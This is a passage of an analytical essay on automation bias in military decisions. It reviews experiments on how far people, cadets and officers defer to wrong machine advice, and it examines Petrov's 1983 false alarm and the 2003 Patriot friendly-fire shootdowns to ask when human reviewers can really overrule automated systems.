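Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether their bonus would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human, sometimes themselves. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more readily than a machine's.

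Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The exception was a group of professionals who made forecasts regularly. They relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

One way to reconcile these findings is that people start with some trust in a machine and lose that trust when they see it fail, especially if they are confident in their own skill. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) is consistent with this. In its experiment, controllers spotted conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand. After working with an imperfect aid, they felt more confident about managing without one. That confidence may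 be sensible when the aid is poor, but it could also lead a controller to switch off a good aid after one day of poor performance.

Whether people accept a machine's advice also depends on the type of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a robot understood morality. One called the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice, and none reported following the advice blindly. Such reports are limited evidence of behaviour, because the flight students also rated their assistant below its true accuracy and then followed most of its wrong instructions.

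Whether rejecting a machine's advice is an error depends on when people should defer to it. Lange argues that a user should normally defer to a system with an established advantage, unless the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something that the system plausibly did not consider. Under this test, an officer has a good reason to reject a target if a patrol saw children there that morning, but may not if the only grounds are that the software was wrong about a different kind of target last week.

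Lange also sets out the opposing view, that people only become less accurate when they mix their own judgment with that of a more reliable authority. This is true if the authority has already taken into account everything they know. Targeting software often does not account for everything the reviewer knows, and an approval step makes little sense unless the reviewer can sometimes add something.

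The same reviewer can trust the software too much in some cases and too little in others. In the drone experiments, people who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had been about 66% confident in it, while those who changed it had been about 50% confident. Confidence is a poor guide if it comes from familiarity. Suppose half of an officer's 1,000 cases come from a district she used to patrol and half from one she has never seen, with 25 wrong targets in each. In the familiar district she overrules the software freely, catching 20 wrong targets but also rejecting 95 correct ones. In the other she rejects only six targets, one of them wrong. Her overall catch rate of 42% and false rejection rate of 11% don't reflect her performance in either district. Telling her to trust the software more would help in the familiar district but do harm in the other, where she already accepts 24 of the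 25 wrong targets.

### What carries over to weapons

People often accept wrong advice from a machine even when they could have known better. Studies have found this among students, pilots and doctors, over several decades and with very different machines. This is the finding most likely to carry over to weapons decisions. The percentages are much less likely to carry over, as a comparison of the main results shows.

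| Task | What people could check against | How often they resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight | Gauges and a map that were always right | 35% of wrong instructions |
| Drone simulation | Memory of a picture shown for under a second | 42% and 33% of disagreements |
| Mammograms | The image itself | 20% to 46% of wrong suggestions, depending on experience |
| Heart tracings | The tracing and the patient | About 75% of wrong diagnoses |

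We can't estimate a targeting cell's catch rate from this range. The drone figures also aren't strictly catch rates, because the robot was sometimes right when it disagreed.

Higher stakes might make people more careful. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse an answer when they had first identified civilians, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a game. An officer approving a real strike may feel that reluctance much more strongly. But the clinicians given wrong heart diagnoses were treating patients, and they still accepted a quarter of the errors. War also adds a pressure that the experiments lacked, because hesitating can get people on the officer's own side killed.

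Training could improve or worsen how people use a machine's advice. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the least experienced, but the professional forecasters' experience made them discount good advice. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to shape how people use AI, because they control testing, doctrine and training. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

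The experiments were also short. The flight students worked for a little over an hour, and the drone participants made 12 decisions. An officer may use the same software for months, working long shifts and going long stretches without seeing an obvious error. She could learn where it tends to fail, but only if somebody tells her which strikes were mistaken. Otherwise, she may start to make the software's mistakes herself. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes three experiments in which people classified images with help from a biased AI. In one, participants kept making the AI's characteristic error after they stopped receiving its help. They showed no sign of recovery as the trials went on, and the bias spread to ambiguous images. An officer who had picked up the software's habits could likewise check a target without it and still make the same mistake.

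## Do military personnel defer to AI advice?

Soldiers might resist a machine's wrong advice better than students and radiologists do because they train for decisions about force, or they might resist it less because speed matters in war and few officers know how the software works. Researchers have only recently begun to test this, often on cadets rather than serving officers. The results so far show less deference than many critics of military AI expect, but some published percentages are easy to misread.

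### Friend or enemy aircraft

The main American experiment used a task from an earlier survey of the general public. For that survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Participants could tell the two apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

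After most answers, a "team member" offered an identification, and the participant could keep the original answer or change it. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so team members described as fully trained were wrong about as often as those still in training.

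Horowitz and Kahn expected deference to rise and then fall as people learned about AI, because someone who knows nothing about it may be wary, someone who knows a little may overrate it, and an expert should know its limits. The researchers built an index of AI background from quiz answers, familiarity with the subject, and experience with programming and everyday applications. In their model, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. That rate rose to a peak of 25% further up the index, then fell to 16% at the top.

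The differences are modest, and the upper end of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to nearly 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The curve also combines changes from right to wrong with changes from wrong to right, so experts who changed their answers less often may have been harder to mislead or harder to correct.

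Horowitz and Kahn defended using members of the public in place of soldiers. They argued that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, and that there was no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently from anyone else.

### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The director of a compulsory course in international relations recruited the cadets by emailing 529 of its students and offering a tiny amount of course credit. About 45% completed the survey, in a median time of 12 minutes.

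Kahn and colleagues' main comparison used rounds in which an AI gave advice and participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, a statistical model in the same paper predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, about twice the observed rates.

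The two pairs of figures differ because they divide by different numbers of rounds. The simple count covers rounds with right as well as wrong advice, although nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right. The model uses only the rounds with wrong advice. If half the advice was wrong, as the random assignment implies, the two calculations nearly agree:

| | Cadets | Public |
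|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong AI answer | 20 | 143 |
| Switches as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switches as a share of wrong-advice rounds, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Model's prediction for wrong-advice rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI, which may explain the small differences that remain. The higher pair of figures better shows how people respond to bad advice. The uncertainty range is fairly wide for the cadets, from 4.4% to 12.1%, and narrower for the public, from 15.0% to 21.3%.

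The figure of about 45% for rejecting correct advice has a more serious problem, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. Someone who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI give the same answer and kept their own would count as having rejected correct advice. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, which would avoid this problem, but its totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If the advice was correct in half of those rounds, people kept their original answer in about nine out of ten of the rounds with correct advice. Many of those original answers were probably already correct.

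The 45% is therefore not a false rejection rate, and it does not show that either group was averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues concede that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the machine. The similar percentages could also hide a real difference, because cadets who made fewer mistakes would have had fewer chances to accept a correction. Rejecting good advice can still be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues interpret the USS *Vincennes*' 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner as a case where the crew rejected the ship's correct identification of a civilian aircraft.

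### How good were the first answers?

In some rounds, cadets had already made the same mistake as the AI, so its advice confirmed their error and they had no reason to switch. The 8.3% therefore doesn't mean that they caught the other 91.7% of the AI's errors. The catch rate depends on how often they were right before they saw the AI's advice.

Cadets answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly and the public 52%. If those scores carried over to the test, and nobody abandoned an answer the AI agreed with, cadets would start 100 rounds of wrong advice with 77 right answers and give up about 8, for a catch rate of 69%. The public would start with 52 and give up about 18, for a catch rate of 34%. Of the cadets' 35-point lead, 25 points would come from better first answers and only 10 from giving up fewer right answers when the AI disagreed. Unaided scores on the test may have been lower, because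 the practice rounds had no time limit. But the calculation shows why an army that wants reviewers to catch errors should care how well they do the task unaided, as well as how much they trust the software.

The public's 52% is barely better than chance, since there were only two possible answers. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice, even from an unreliable source, so some of what the paper counts as automation bias in the public may have been a sensible response to not knowing. The cadets' advantage remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

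Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to follow wrong advice, though they accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, averaging 0.41 on the background index against 0.25 for the public. But the index did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model accounted for which group people belonged to. The model could detect only a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. West Point also selects its students, so some of the difference may have existed before they arrived.

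The adviser's level of testing mattered more to the cadets than whether it was an AI or a person. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in training. The rates were almost the same for AI and human advisers (6.5% and 6.1%). In the public sample, neither description had a clear effect. The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of switching, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact levels.

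Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. The cadets responded reasonably to what they knew, but they couldn't tell from the description whether the advice was right. Similarly, an officer in a targeting cell who hears that the software has passed extensive tests may trust it more, even if the testers used desert imagery and she is reviewing buildings in a city.

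### From the classroom to a targeting cell

The West Point cadets in the experiment were training to become army officers but did not yet approve targets. They were about 23 on average and had not used the system before. A serving analyst, having seen many more images, might spot errors better, or might have come to rely on a tool after months of good results.

The comparison with the public has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that most people's knowledge of AI had probably changed little. Their argument is plausible for recognising aircraft, but less so for people's willingness to take a machine's advice. The cadets were also 72% male and all attended one American institution, while the public sample was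 43% male and came from nine countries.

The experiment could not detect errors of omission, where cadets overlook a problem because the machine gave no advice. It gave participants no chance to revise their answer when no advice arrived.

The experiment also did not test a long shift. The cadets made ten decisions in about 12 minutes, with advice that was wrong half the time and no real aircraft at risk. An officer whose software has been right all week has more reason to stop checking it than a cadet using an unfamiliar system for the first time. The experiment does show that young officers in training can often keep a correct answer when a machine's advice contradicts it, at least for a few minutes and with a picture they can check.

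### Other tests on military subjects

Kahn and colleagues describe the results of their West Point study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but that claim is too broad. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe another experiment that gave military trainees wrong output from a supposed AI and recorded what they did. Its ethics approval number, 474-22, suggests that the project began in 2022. The West Point study may still be the first to count how often military subjects abandoned their own answer for a machine's wrong one.

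Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon and protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a phone or a camera. The trainee could click a mouse to fire, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

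Neither correct nor wrong labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets gave the software little weight because they trusted their own eyes. They warn against assuming the same would happen in battle. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because it included at most 972 decisions, divided among correct labels, wrong labels and no labels.

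The type of advice may matter too. Earlier research found that wrong recommendations can do more damage than wrongly organised information, and a label that reads "rifle" describes an object without recommending a shot. The Australian cadets could also watch the stranger's hands, whereas an officer looking at an aerial picture of the old barracks cannot see that the soldiers have left. The result is encouraging for reviewers who can observe the relevant fact directly, but it provides little evidence about those who depend on a database.

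*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger Israeli study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is closer to targeting because it examined decisions about strikes. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

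In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was particularly clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

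The result challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. Shereshevsky is right that legal and ethical writing often treats this assumption as settled without evidence from military decision-makers. The experiment involved strikes and civilian harm, while the cadets at West Point only had to name an aircraft. That may be one reason the Israeli participants responded differently to people and machines and the cadets did not.

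But people who prefer a human source to a machine may still miss the machine's errors. Suppose officers approve 80% of wrong targets when a human analyst recommends them and 65% when software does. They are more sceptical of the software but still approve about two-thirds of its wrong targets.

The same caution applies to the effect of explanations. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, they led officers to evaluate the software's advice more thoughtfully. They also closed the gap in approvals, but this could mean either that officers had become better at recognising good targets or that they had become more willing to approve any target, good or bad.

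### What officers say about trust

Other studies have measured how much officers trust AI without giving them its advice. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, so they had far more experience than the cadets. Each read descriptions of an imaginary war against a major power in which the US Army had adopted a new AI technology.

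Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to run from zero to one. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least. They also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, more when it was not fully autonomous, and more when international rules governed it. Their answers agreed 87% of the time when they saw the same description twice, so the ratings were not careless.

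Lushenko argues that his findings contradict scholars who think military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The findings do show that officers distinguish between systems when they have time to consider a description of them, but cannot show what an officer does when a system recommends the wrong building as a target.

The West Point data suggest that stated trust in AI should be treated separately from actual deference to it. Cadets and the public had nearly the same average score on the index of trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), yet the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. In the model, the index did not predict errors either. Answers to one question did match the groups' behaviour, as the public tended to agree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets tended to disagree. A specific belief about accuracy may tell us more about deference than general trust in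 AI does.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve AI they do not trust. Outside the armed forces, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that those who saw more risk in AI were, if anything, more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may regard military AI as dangerous but necessary. Officers could hold the same view, in which case the fears they report in surveys would be a poor guide to what they approve.

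The officer may also have little choice but to defer. Kahn and colleagues write that an armed force could adopt procedures that tell its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would blame the resulting errors on the commanders who wrote the procedures rather than on operator bias, and they propose studying the problem in experiments with whole teams. For example, the targeting cell's procedure could require a written justification for every rejection but none for an approval. With 43 seconds per case, an officer could then approve almost everything the software recommended even if she didn't trust it at all.

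## What happened when crews had seconds or minutes to overrule a warning system?

Two real episodes had far higher stakes than any experiment on deference could. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly dismissed a satellite warning of an American nuclear attack. In 2003 American soldiers operating Patriot missile batteries in Iraq and Kuwait believed false warnings and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. None of these systems used modern AI, but in each case people had little time to question a machine's conclusion. The officer and the soldiers differed in how much they had of the three things a human buffer needs: time, independent evidence, and the authority and will to refuse.

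### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty that night in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a satellite system for detecting American missile launches. The Soviet Union was already on alert. Its forces had shot down an airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and feared retaliation, as Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. Just after midnight, Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and within minutes it reported four more.

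Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. He told David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999 that people don't start a war with only five missiles. He expected a real first strike to be massive, because a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to hit back. He also knew that Oko was new and thought the military had rushed it into service with flaws. After about five minutes, he told his superiors that the alarm was false.

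Petrov had little other evidence. Soviet ground radars were independent of the satellites, but they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, some minutes after a satellite could detect its launch. At first, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that other operators had registered no missiles, but that under the protocol he was supposed to rely on the computer's output.

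Petrov's best independent evidence was his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin. Suppose he thought a real attack had a 5% chance of starting with so few missiles, and a malfunction had a 25% chance of producing about that many. If he had otherwise considered the two explanations equally likely, the number of missiles alone would have made a false alarm five times as likely as an attack. These figures are invented, and Petrov was less certain than they imply, since he later put his odds at about 50-50.

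Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors registered as the glare of rocket engines. All five launch reports therefore came from the same error, although five reports might easily have looked like stronger evidence than one.

Petrov could not order or forbid a nuclear launch. His job was to assess the warning and report it. According to Hoffman, the warnings came so quickly that the system automatically alerted the general staff before Petrov reached a conclusion. Petrov, the officer responsible for the system, then told the general staff that he did not believe the warnings.

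Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war is disputed. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations claimed that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have launched nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single warning system, and that radars and other sources would have had to confirm the attack. If so, the radars would probably have exposed the error even if Petrov had endorsed the alarm. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described the Soviet system at the time as geared to expect an attack and retaliate very quickly. Both may be right, because frightened leaders may not wait for confirmation even when a rule requires it. Petrov at least made it easier for them to wait by reporting the alarm as false.

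His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in the log. He said he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

### What a Patriot crew controlled

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them for a crew of about two in a van. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

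John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded skies, where the software has more chances to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed that guidance in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. The Army was very pleased with the results, and Hawley's 1992 paper warning against relying on automatic mode did not persuade it.

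The 2003 campaign gave crews good reasons to trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

But friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have shown about ten false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that believed every missile symbol would have been wrong about half the time. The one-in-4,000 rate is hypothetical, but the board also found that with so many chances for error, even very improbable failures could lead to friendly fire. It concluded that operating largely automatically,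 with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks better than this war.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They received no answer and launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

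The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world and was broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The inquiry thought a definition based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been much narrower.

The software also used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria, so the crew repeated one of its tests when they queried the aircraft. A single fault defeated both checks, which made this a shared-cause error. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power loss that the cockpit did not display. The navigator had checked the switches and had no reason to think anything was wrong.

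Two other sources of information might have helped the crew. The battery could query aircraft in an encrypted mode, but it lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. A failed power supply might have disabled the simpler mode too, although the inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Headquarters could also have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from other units, not that it chose its own targets.

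According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the crew had to act. Either way, the crew's training discouraged them from using all the time they had. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

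The crew might have avoided the shootdown just by waiting, even without identifying the target as a Tornado. The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the supposed missile appeared to be heading for the crew's position, so waiting could have killed them if it had been real. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that they had complied but faulted the rules for not adequately protecting a friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled.

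Human control here was largely nominal. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, but the summary does not specify the firing mode, so their role could have ranged from authorising the shot to letting the system proceed. Either way, they could have prevented the launch, but they had no working source of information that contradicted the screen, and they had been trained to believe it.

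The system's success against ballistic missiles was also poor evidence of how well it identified anti-radiation missiles. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, of which nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. The Tornado was the only target those units engaged as an anti-radiation missile, so the label the crew trusted was wrong the only time they acted on it.

### The F/A-18

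After the Tornado shootdown, some Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot.

On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile over central Iraq. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and electromagnetic interference had created a false track on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for a shot. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, in which a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. He either did not know they were in that mode or forgot, in the rush, what it would do. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, used for the last part of the flight, found no missile and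 locked on to an F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The interceptor hit the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The director's order launched the missile, but he had not decided to fire. The Army had made one command both prepare a launcher and release its missile, and he meant only to prepare the launchers. If he had given no order, they would have stayed on standby and White would probably have lived. A log could truthfully record that nothing fired until an officer gave an order, which would look like a human in the loop.

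Central Command's official summary gives a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked the jet's path as a missile's. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the battery itself was one of the missile's targets. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles to be launched. NBC News adds that the investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but that the published summary gave no details.

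The accounts disagree about whether the radar had mislabelled a real aircraft or shown something that did not exist, and about what the centre ordered. The second disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because an order to make the launchers ready had the same effect as an order to fire. Hawley's account is more detailed and explains how the missile was launched. He took part in the Army's follow-up work and read documents from the inquiries, but his account is still one expert's recollection, published 14 years later.

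In both accounts, the director lacked good independent evidence. Two batteries of the same type are a weak check on each other. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had criticised Patriot's performance in the 1991 war, suspected that radars at nearby batteries were interfering with each other, according to MIT Technology Review. If he was right, a second battery could help cause the error it seemed to confirm.

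An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

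### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded first. After the second shootdown, it barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. That prevented any more mistaken launches, but there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. In Hawley's view, the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested. The Air Force still held the authority to approve launches when he wrote in 2017.

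The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, so preparing a launcher no longer counts as permission to fire it. This removes the ambiguity that led to White's death, but it does not give the operator better evidence about the target.

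The Army made other changes meant to supply that evidence. It added oversight to the chain of command, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and had instructors teach crews how to question the system's classification of a track. The Army also tried out a larger command post, modelled on the combat information centres of Navy cruisers, because two people in a van could no longer follow everything they needed to know. Hawley thought the most important change may have been that the Army accepted the system could be wrong.

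Hawley observed the preparations for a 2006 test of new Patriot software and the new command post. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required level of performance. During the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". According to Armed Forces Journal, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing reported after a later test that the increasingly complex system demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

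The head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and for a cockpit warning that would work in every kind of failure. Both measures address the error well before a Patriot crew has to decide whether to fire. If the Tornado's crew had known that their IFF was dead, they could have followed the procedure for returning without it, and the Patriot crew might never have faced that decision.

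### What training could not fix

Poor training contributed to the shootdowns. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the operators' courses never covered this. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and considered the system too lethal for crews trained to such a low standard. Inexperienced people also tended to hold key positions. Hawley argues that the operators should not take too much of the blame, because designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made the decisive choices years earlier.

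Better training could fix some of these problems. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School built a demonstration course in which soldiers repeatedly practiced demanding problems under expert instructors, and a trial with soldiers from a Patriot unit had positive results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more. Routine transfers also moved soldiers on before they could become experts, which takes several years.

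Better training would not solve the problem of vigilance. The general who asked for Hawley's help in 2004 described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, an operator who has watched the system behave correctly all day has to notice the exception, work out what is happening and intervene. Hawley came to think that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that it is often unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for such a job. Simulators are of limited help because it is hard to prepare crews for the extreme situations in which they would need to step in.

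The automatic mode made the job harder because it gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He complains that officials have been satisfied with human control of air defences that meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

Hawley warns that operators who control the system too tightly could be overwhelmed when many missiles attack at once, so he does not conclude that a person should approve every shot. He also considers it a fault to trust automation too little. Air traffic controllers, nuclear submarine crews and flight-deck crews on aircraft carriers are his examples of people who sustain the wariness that Patriot units lacked. Their example suggests that organisations can improve vigilance, though doing so often requires a distinct culture that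 puts a group at odds with the larger organisation around it.

*Machine Failing* instead traces the 2003 shootdowns to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. Hawley would agree with part of this, since he complains that the Pentagon tests systems with their users too late to redesign them. But he also calls the shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense, which makes them sound less preventable than his own evidence does. Even with a poorly trained Patriot crew, the Tornado could have survived if the software had defined anti-radiation missiles more narrowly, and earlier tests had revealed problems of that kind.

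### How much two cases can prove

| Condition | Soviet alarm | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Several minutes, out of a missile flight of about half an hour | A minute at most, with training to fire early | Very little, and none once a launcher was ready |
| Independent evidence | Knowledge of how an attack would probably start, with radar data to follow | None that worked | A second battery that made the same mistake |
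| Authority and will to refuse | Could reject the warning but not decide on retaliation | Could hold fire but had learned to trust the system | Could leave the launchers on standby but did not realise that his order would fire them |

The comparison fits the theory that a reviewer needs all three conditions, but it cannot show which mattered most, because Petrov was better off in nearly every respect. Also, if he wrongly dismissed a real attack, the radars might still detect it in time for his leaders to respond, whereas the Patriot crew might be dead within a minute if they wrongly dismissed a real missile. That difference might reasonably lead people with identical training to behave differently.

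Knowing how it ended also makes Petrov's success seem more instructive than it is. By his own estimate, he had about an even chance of being right. If the United States had started a war with five missiles, the same reasoning would look like a disastrous failure to trust the evidence. We can't infer from one correct refusal how often a policy of doubting such alarms would succeed.

The larger difficulty is that successful interventions leave few traces. A mistaken shot leaves wreckage and usually leads to an inquiry. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy produced a 152-page investigation after the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed another. When an operator correctly ignores a false track, the only trace may be a symbol that disappears from a screen. Even Petrov's case, which involved a possible nuclear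 war, did not become public until the 1990s.

The Patriot crews probably had unrecorded successes too. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery in 2003, described operators seeing ballistic missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as missiles, according to *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004). Only two friendly aircraft were hit, so most of these sightings cannot have ended that way. But we do not know how many false tracks there were, or whether operators rejected them or the software corrected itself.

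Without those numbers, nobody can work out the crews' catch rate. If they fired on two false tracks that only an operator could stop, they caught 50% if they faced four such tracks and 95% if they faced 40. Those rates would justify very different opinions of the crews.

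## What happens to review when AI produces targets by the thousand?

The Patriot crews ran out of time because the objects on their screens seemed to be closing fast. A headquarters planning strikes on buildings can run out of time because it has so many to review. It could spend an hour studying any one building before deciding, but five reviewers can't give an hour each to a thousand. In Gaza and then in Iran, armed forces used software that could supply targets on that scale.

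### What a Maven user sees

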